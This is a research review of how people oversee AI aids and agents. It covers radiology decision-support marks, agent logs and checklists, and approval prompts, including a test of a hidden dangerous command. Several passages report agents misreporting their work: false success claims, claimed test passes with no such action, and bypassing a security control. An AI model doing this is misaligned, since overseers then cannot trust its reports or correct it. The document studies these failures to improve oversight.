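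The total is 820 in each of the last two rows, so a hospital that measured only the total could not tell the two cases apart. But if the aid fails on children's doses, reviewers miss 140 of the 200 wrong doses for children, 60 more than they would with no aid.

### Where readers look when there are marks

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 screening mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists read them with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the AI, they looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds against 4.4) and their gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% against 11.1%). The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The share of cancers they caught rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, but this increase was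 not statistically significant (p = .06). Reading time hardly changed.

The radiologists therefore searched less of the image and still became more accurate on average. That average includes cancers the AI scored high and any it scored low, so it doesn't show whether the narrower search made them miss more of the low-scored cancers.

Marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs, 120 of which contained a nodule or larger mass. Boxes made to look like AI output correctly marked 96 of these 120. On those 96 images, the radiologists first looked at the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner when it had a box. But they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. All three read the images with boxes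 first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so growing familiarity may explain part of the difference in time.

The three radiologists responded very differently to abnormalities that had no box. One went along with the boxes on about 95% of all images. With boxes, this radiologist's catch rate on marked abnormalities rose from 82% to 99%, but on 12 images that had an abnormality and no box, the radiologist's catches fell from eight to two. The overall catch rate barely changed (79.2% without boxes, 80.8% with them), though the false-alarm rate halved from 36.7% to 18.3%. The radiologist using boxes did about as well as the boxes alone, which had a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

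The other two radiologists caught slightly more of the 12 unmarked abnormalities when boxes were in use than when they were not (eight versus seven, and seven versus five). Twelve images are too few to establish either pattern.

### One finding can hide the next

People can also miss an error because they have just found another one. Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss a second. They call this satisfaction of search, and psychologists now call the errors subsequent search misses. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, report that the effect accounts for up to a third of some kinds of reading error in radiology. Students searching for a T among Ls show the same effect, so it does not depend on medical training or images.

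The name "satisfaction of search" comes from the idea that radiologists feel satisfied after the first finding and stop looking. The evidence for this idea is mixed. In one of the studies that Adamo and colleagues review, radiologists spent as long on chest images with several abnormalities as on images with one, which suggests they had kept searching. But in laboratory experiments, people who searched for less time after finding a first target missed more second targets.

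Another explanation is that finding one target prepares people to look for similar ones. In simulated baggage screening, people missed fewer second targets when these were identical to the first, for example two pistols. They still missed some, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. The first target may also occupy attention and working memory. When researchers removed it from the screen once it had been found, people missed fewer second targets.

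A mark could affect a reviewer in much the same way as finding a first error, because it shows them an error without a search. A reviewer who has just confirmed five highlighted wrong figures may keep looking for wrong figures and overlook a missing warning. If the memory explanation is right, removing each highlight once the reviewer has dealt with it could help, though the experiment that suggests this did not involve marks from an aid.

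Satisfaction of search can't explain all misses of unmarked errors. In Matsumoto and colleagues' experiment, one radiologist caught the abnormality in only two of 12 images that had no box. Each image had a single abnormality, so there was no first finding to distract the radiologist, who more likely took the absence of a box as a sign that the image was normal.

### Marks shown at once, afterwards or on request

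If marks discourage people from searching for themselves, delaying the marks might help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this with students who had learned to spot cancers in mammograms. In each condition, a student viewed 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. A box marked the cancer correctly in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20 and was missing from 20. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box.

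The two experiments each had 20 students and two conditions. In one condition, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, students first answered without boxes. They could then ask to see the boxes in Experiment 1, and always saw them in Experiment 2.

| Experiment | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | On request | 32% | 17% |
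| 2 | With the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| 2 | Always after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Students asked for the boxes on only 34% of images, so they missed some cancers that a correct box would have shown them. They also saw fewer wrong boxes, which cause false alarms. Discrimination (d′) was about the same in both conditions.

Students missed fewer cancers when the boxes always appeared after their first answer than when they appeared at once, but only because of the images in which the box was in the wrong place. When the box was correct, they missed more cancers if it appeared later (11% against 6%). Kunar suggests that they were reluctant to change their first answer. Kunar's figures imply that showing the boxes at once would lead to fewer misses if the aid correctly marked more than roughly 75 to 85% of cancers, with the exact point depending on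 how Kunar averaged the three types of image.

It is also uncertain whether the students really found the extra cancers. They had to say only whether a cancer was present, not where, so a student who changed an answer to "present" because of a misplaced box received credit for a cancer they had not seen. Students took an average of 1.25 seconds to give their first answer and half a second to give their second, so they probably did not search the image again.

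A first search may also be less thorough when people know that marks will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in people without medical training in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* According to Kunar, the participants covered less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when there were no marks at all. Kunar's own experiments always included marks at some stage, so they can't show whether the students' first search was less thorough for this reason.

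An earlier study by Hupse and colleagues supported showing marks on request, but cancers were common in its mammograms, and rare targets are harder to find. In an experiment that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did. An aid that works well in a test where errors are common may work less well when they are rare.

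### When the AI's verdict is wrong

Some aids give a verdict on the whole item instead of marking a place. Bernstein and colleagues tested how wrong verdicts affect radiologists. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, each image came with the word "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from an AI program. The researchers chose the verdicts themselves and made 12 wrong, labelling four cancers "normal" and eight healthy images "abnormal".

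In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's verdicts would be deleted, and in two others that the verdicts would be kept on file. In one of those two sessions, a box also outlined the suspicious region in every "abnormal" image. One radiologist realized the cover story was false, so the analysis includes only the other five. The table shows their error rates on the 12 images with wrong AI verdicts.

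| Session | Cancers missed when the AI's verdict was "normal" | False alarms when the AI's verdict was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Verdict kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Verdict deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Verdict kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists almost never missed these four cancers without AI, but they missed between a fifth and a third of them when the AI's wrong verdict of "normal" appeared beside the image. The eight healthy images must have looked suspicious, since the radiologists raised false alarms on half of them without AI. The AI's wrong verdicts raised that share to over 80%. When the AI's verdict was correct, the radiologists did better than without AI.

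The box seems to have reduced misses from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = .04), but the reason is unclear. A "normal" verdict never came with a box, so the four cancers had none in any session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving the radiologists better able to examine images without one. However, the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading each image for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement. The difference also amounts to only two or three misses, since five radiologists read four images each, for 20 readings per session.

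Radiologists also raised more false alarms when the AI's verdict would stay on file (86.0%) than when the researchers would delete it (80.5%, p = .03). Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is on record, perhaps because agreeing seems safer if they are later sued. The difference is about two readings out of 40, and the difference in misses was not significant. The radiologists faced no legal risk in the experiment, so the effect in a hospital could be larger.

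Explaining an AI's verdict may not protect reviewers from wrong advice. In an experiment with simulated AI advice, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest radiographs. Some saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis, and the others saw a typical image of that diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 23.6% and 26.1%, which did not differ significantly. Physicians who saw boxes also tended to accept the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

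That experiment gave every physician advice, so it does not show how many of the wrong diagnoses they would have avoided alone. Results for other kinds of explanation are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* lists 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

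### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants. They describe all 48 as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds while viewing graphs of each recording, and classified each sound as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

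The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90% for the first ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. For the last ten sounds, the researchers also showed graphs from different recordings than the audio, to give participants another sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. The AI was always wrong by then and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake meant agreeing with it. Among those who judged first, the accuracy of initial answers had not fallen significantly over the four blocks, so many of them must have given up a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

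The evidence that judging first made people less accurate is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. The difference in the last block, calculated from the means and standard deviations, was 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +27. Over all four blocks, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .72), although it changed over time in significantly different ways (p = .037).

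Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Participants who judged first became less confident in their own first answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves more than the AI.

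Kunar's students, by contrast, missed fewer cancers when they answered before seeing the marks. This may be because a box gives people a specific place to check, whereas a bare verdict on a heart sound does not. Kunar's boxes also stayed equally reliable throughout, while the heart-sound AI got steadily worse until it was always wrong. AI failures in practice may be less extreme and harder to notice.

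### Highlights in AI-written text

Highlights in text can mark the evidence for an answer or the parts that may be wrong, and these two uses can push readers in opposite directions. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a language model tags the important facts in a question and the places in its answer that rely on them, so that an interface can highlight both. In a test with 63 users, the highlights made checking about 25% faster but also made users more inclined to believe an answer was right. This shift in criterion makes wrong answers easier to miss. *HoT* also cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues, in which good highlights saved time in classification tasks and poor ones reduced accuracy.

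In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests that software could detect and highlight such inconsistencies.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested highlights on suspected errors. Twelve people each read 80 of 100 AI-written answers about a fictional company's internal documents. The researchers had planted errors in 63 of the 100, using sentences that either contradicted the documents or had no support in them. For each answer, participants had five minutes to complete three quiz questions and could open the source documents.

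Participants answered 78.1% of the quiz questions correctly without highlights and 84.4% with suspected errors highlighted in a single colour. They scored 87.5% with separate colours for contradictions and unsupported claims, and 86.9% with a short explanation of each suspected error added. All three kinds of highlighting were significantly better than none, but neither the second colour nor the explanations improved scores significantly further. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful.

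These results show the benefit of highlighting when the aid misses nothing. The AI model that chose the highlights flagged all 104 sentences with planted errors, along with 19 of the 501 sound sentences. Participants had no unmarked errors to overlook, so the experiment could not detect the harm that Alberdi and colleagues found with mammograms. When Kamei and colleagues flipped the labels in a smaller exploratory test, participants were less accurate. The quiz measured whether participants ended up with the right information, which is not quite the same as catching the error.

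Similarly, the evaluation of Spotlight on AI-written code did not test whether reviewers would overlook faults in the rest of the code when the selected regions were marked.

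## Logs, summaries and checklists of what an AI agent did

A person checking an AI agent's work often has less independent evidence than a radiologist checking an AI's reading of an X-ray, because the agent wrote most of what the person reads about its work. The radiologist can still look at the X-ray, which the AI had no part in making.

Magentic-UI, a research program from Microsoft that can browse the web, run code and handle files, has a fairly typical display. It first shows a plan that the user can edit. While the agent works, a column of text lists each action and the reason for it, and short summaries group the actions into stages. A second panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots, which the user can open from the matching line of text. At the end, the user gets an answer and a summary of how the agent reached it. The whole record of steps, reasoning and screenshots is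 called the trace.

Traces are often too long to read in full. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* examined 5,851 sessions with coding agents and found a median of 59 actions per session. A reviewer who reads only some of the entries won't see errors in the rest. A summary takes less time to read, but it can omit the faulty step or describe it as a success.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed paid more attention when the work was important or risky. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

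### Wrong results with the full log on screen

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the AI agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The table shows how often the person and the agent together ended up with a wrong result, excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults.

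| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The aquarium also charged Washington State residents a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

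Some participants ended up with wrong results even though they had noticed a problem. One saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough". Another noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Participants were also dividing their attention between three tasks, and they had no other display to compare with the log. The study shows that people with a full log still end up with wrong results, but it doesn't show how many of those results a better log would prevent.

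### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A "citation" display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. A "specification" display listed requirements and assumptions. If the user wanted a train ticket for a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent had filtered the search to Fridays. Assumptions were choices the agent made because the user had not specified them, such as leaving guests out of a museum membership.

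The flowchart shows how the agent reached its answer (process-centred), while the specification shows whether the answer meets the request (outcome-centred). The citation display combines both approaches.

Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, used all three designs to judge finished tasks. With each design, they saw two wrong answers and one right one, and they could still consult the full log. The counts in the table are computed from the published percentages.

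| Design | Right judgement on wrong answers | Right judgement on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 s |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 s |

The gap between the flowchart and the specification is six judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +54 percentage points. The tasks also differed between designs, and people spent longest on the specification, so the displays may not account for the whole gap. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

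The full log was the least popular display overall, with an average rank of 3.00 out of 4. But when eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, the full log came first (2.00), narrowly ahead of the specification (2.25). The flowchart came last (3.25).

### Quicker checking without more catches

The third study tested an interface that linked the specification to the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Reviewers could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant log entry and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. The study compared this interface with a copy of the standard Magentic-UI log.

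Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with the standard log and four with the new interface. Half of the outputs were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues balanced the order and which tasks were shown in which interface, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the three designs. Participants had about five minutes per task and could browse the web freely.

When participants correctly rejected a wrong output, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the standard log (Hedges' g = −0.65). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so even this gain in speed is uncertain. Accuracy was 77% with the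 new interface and 73% with the standard log (g = 0.18).

The paper doesn't report a catch rate separately from accuracy, but its results are detailed enough to compute one. Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, 24 of them on wrong outputs:

Standard log: 48 − 35 right = 13 mistakes; 13 − 2 false alarms = 11 misses; 24 − 11 = 13 caught

New interface: 48 − 37 right = 11 mistakes; 11 − 0 false alarms = 11 misses; 24 − 11 = 13 caught

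The number of false alarms is inferred from participants' confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. When participants rejected correct outputs using the standard log, their ratings averaged 1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two rejections, one rated 1 and the other 2. The paper lists no such rejections for the new interface. The average ratings for all the other outcomes also fit these counts.

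By this calculation, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs (54%) with each interface, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. With so few judgements, the result is compatible with a true difference in catch rate of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction.

The new interface had a clearer effect on confidence:

| What the participant did | Average confidence, standard log | Average confidence, new interface |
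|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right output | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong output | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong output | 3.54 | 4.23 |

The new interface raised people's confidence most when they accepted wrong outputs (g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). With the standard log, they were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have looked for errors by asking for a second opinion on every hesitant approval. With the new interface that difference disappeared, and hesitant approvals would have been no more likely than confident ones to contain an error. These averages come from only 11 misses per interface, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

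Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised confidence. The researchers made the ticks, links and highlights by hand, based on the agent's account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, repeating the agent's mistake in a more reassuring form. Software that generated the checklist might introduce further errors, or correct some if it checked the evidence independently.

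Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life.

### Why a reasonable process persuades reviewers

In the study of the three designs, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

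Data & Society (2026), a research institute, attributes many agent failures to a "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. A flowchart exposes bad plans well. One participant correctly rejected an answer about hikes because the flowchart had no step to check whether the people who reviewed the hikes had taken children along. But a box labelled "find the youth ticket price" would look the same whether the agent had found the price, misread it or made it up.

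Agents often carry out a sensible plan badly, so a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose that 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the reviewer should put the chance of a wrong answer at:

(0.30 × 0.85) / (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 28%

The chance has hardly changed, though the reviewer may feel a good deal more certain.

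Supporting evidence can mislead people in a similar way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because a screenshot supported every criterion they could think of, and some had not opened all of the screenshots. In the comparison of the two interfaces, people tended to check the arithmetic, or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, for example, checking the sum would not reveal that one of the prices was a guess.

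Hiding the process would not solve this problem. People using the specification felt cut off from the agent's steps and went back to the original log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. In the last study, which linked the specification to the log, participants less often cited a reasonable process as their reason for accepting a wrong answer. But a checklist can also seem reasonable, and one participant in that study accepted a result because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

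### What the agent did not do

A log lists the agent's actions, so it has no entry for a website the agent never visited. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete. Another objected that a reviewer who follows the citations sees only the sources the agent chose, when others might give a different answer. Checking every recipe cited in the tuna task would confirm that each contained tuna but would not reveal the recipes the agent had left out.

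Unstated assumptions are just as hard to find. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user was a Washington resident. For the Seattle Aquarium, where a visitor has to tick a box to see resident prices, it consistently assumed that the user was not a resident. The agent seems to have chosen whichever option took less work. Neither log would look odd by itself, and a reviewer who didn't know about the resident price would have no reason to question the total.

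A display can show such a choice in one line, for example "assumes that you do not live in Washington". Participants praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. Participants also wanted to know when the agent had looked for something and failed to find it. A plain unticked box would not show whether the agent had found nothing or had found evidence that a requirement was not met.

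A list of an agent's assumptions helps only if a person or program recognises that the agent made them. Two participants suspected that a short or empty list meant something was missing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitoring software can find consequential choices that the agent did not bring to the user's attention, and point to evidence that the user can check.

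### How agents report their own work

Reading an agent's final message is the quickest way to check its work, but it may reveal very little about whether the agent succeeded. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks, and it failed 71. The agent reported success in 64 of those failures. Of the other seven, six reached the limit of 100 steps and one was stopped by a content filter. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

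The agent reported success 331 times, and 64 of those reports were false. Reading a success report should therefore have lowered a user's estimate of the chance of failure only from 19.7% (71/361) to 19.3% (64/331). Although four out of five success reports were true, they were almost useless as evidence because the agent reported success nearly every time. A weaker agent solved 32% of the same tasks, and 45% of its success reports were true, so its reports carried some information.

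The trace contained better clues than the final message. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible and then reported that it was done. Kumar and colleagues found phrases such as "not working" and "different approach" in the agent's reasoning in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. That means 31% of the runs with such a phrase failed, compared with 7% of the runs without one. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so the agent had more chances to write such a phrase, which explains part of the difference. Even so, a summary that leaves out the agent's doubts removes a useful warning.

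*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that a coding agent's final report referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log, but the omissions make it hard to reconstruct what happened. When a language model tried to list the agent's actions from the report alone, its lists scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

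In some reports, the agent claimed a result without having taken the action needed to establish it. In one session it reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. In another, it reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. The study doesn't give a reliable rate for such claims, because the researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, and its judgments agreed poorly with a human coder's. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged 67% to be supported, while the coder judged 36% to be.

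When an agent departed from its original plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. Reports tended to match the log more closely when the agent had followed its plan. The researchers compared the order of actions implied by each report with the order in the plan and in the log, using broad types of action such as reading, writing and running code. This measure is coarse, because a typical report made only four claims, and it doesn't show that any particular statement was false. A reviewer may still take agreement between the report and the plan as confirmation, though the agent wrote both and may have done something else.

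Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. Inaccurate reporting by the agent played a part in 22.58% of them, or about 3,600. The true number of inaccurate reports is probably higher, because this count excludes those that developers didn't notice or corrected without complaint.

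Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of these episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of problems fell. But when they analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either group. Inaccurate reporting was more common in command-line sessions (26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in editors), and those sessions made up more of the data in later months, which may explain part of the trend.

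### Checks that miss the faulty part

Reviewers who distrust the agent's report can test the work themselves, but they will find an error only if their test exercises the faulty part. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect, a seeded error that the check did not detect. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

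Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In the billing task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

Almost everyone did some checking beyond the automatic test. The table shows what happened in the 43 cases where the defect remained.

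| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. These cases resemble search errors in radiology, while only five of the 43 resemble recognition or decision errors. A list of untested requirements might therefore help more than a clearer display of the results, though Dissanayake and colleagues did not try one.

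As in the comparison of Magentic-UI's interfaces, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have exposed the other defects.

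The catch rate also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. The overall rate of 39% applies to this set of seeded errors and isn't an estimate for coding agents in general.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed check and the defect. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

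### Users' accounts and strategies for overseeing agents

Experienced users expect the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find descriptions of agents handling a task in ways the user had not wanted. The model identified 6,623 such failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 types. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had falsely reported updating one of 15 files.

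Mittal and colleagues then showed short scenarios to 73 people who used agents regularly. Each person rated five types of failure for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Across all 23 types, failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). The types that people considered both serious and hard to notice included false reports of actions and cases where the agent bypassed a security control.

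These ratings are opinions about how easy failures are to notice, and they don't measure who noticed them. People may also judge a failure to be more serious because it would be hard to spot. Participants who had experienced a type of failure thought it was easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible, but people know only about the failures that came to their attention.

Mittal and colleagues argue that a chronological log makes users work out what each step was for, and they suggest grouping actions under the user's goals instead. This resembles the specification display and could have the same weakness if the agent decides which actions belong under which goal.

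Besides improving displays, designers can reduce the harm from missed errors by changing how a person and an agent share control. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of dividing control between a person and a web-browsing agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The agent took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but users did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible.

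A plan can therefore be useful even if it barely raises the share of problematic actions that users catch. Suppose an agent attempts 20 problematic actions and the user stops half, so ten go through. If planning cuts the attempts to 12 and the user still stops half, six go through. A study that counted only the problematic actions that went through would record a 40% improvement, although the user was no better at catching them.

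## Approval prompts for single agent actions

A person who reviews a finished task can find harm only after the agent has done it. Many agents therefore show an approval prompt before running a command, sending a file or deleting something, so that a person can allow or refuse that one action.

The usual approval prompt shows one action, little context and two buttons. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. If the command starts a script, for example, the user sees the script's name but not what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. These counts are not failure rates, because incident reports leave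 out cases where a prompt worked.

A harmful action can also look harmless even when it is fully visible. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has copied raw invoice data into the file. A larger or sharper prompt would not reveal the invoice data.

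Approval prompts are frequent, and the actions are nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of prompts, and 97% in a later count. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all actions. To measure how often reviewers catch dangerous actions, researchers have to test them on known dangerous actions.

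### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of approval prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up by a research vendor. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

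The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that judges each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the testers stopped 6 commands that the check allowed, and the check stopped 800 that the testers approved. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

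| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the check stopped alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They were therefore least useful as a backup on the commands that the check allowed, where a backup was needed. Some commands may simply have appeared less dangerous, making both the testers and the check more likely to allow them.

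Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early.

### Limits of the test

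The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. They may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, or hurried to finish a paid task. Developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, since it published the results when it announced that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company chose the task, the commands and the comparison, though this is no reason to doubt the counts.

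The human results also lack a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the testers were poor at recognising danger or reluctant to refuse. The table shows how discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c) would change with the false-alarm rate at a fixed catch rate of 13.6%.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.10 |

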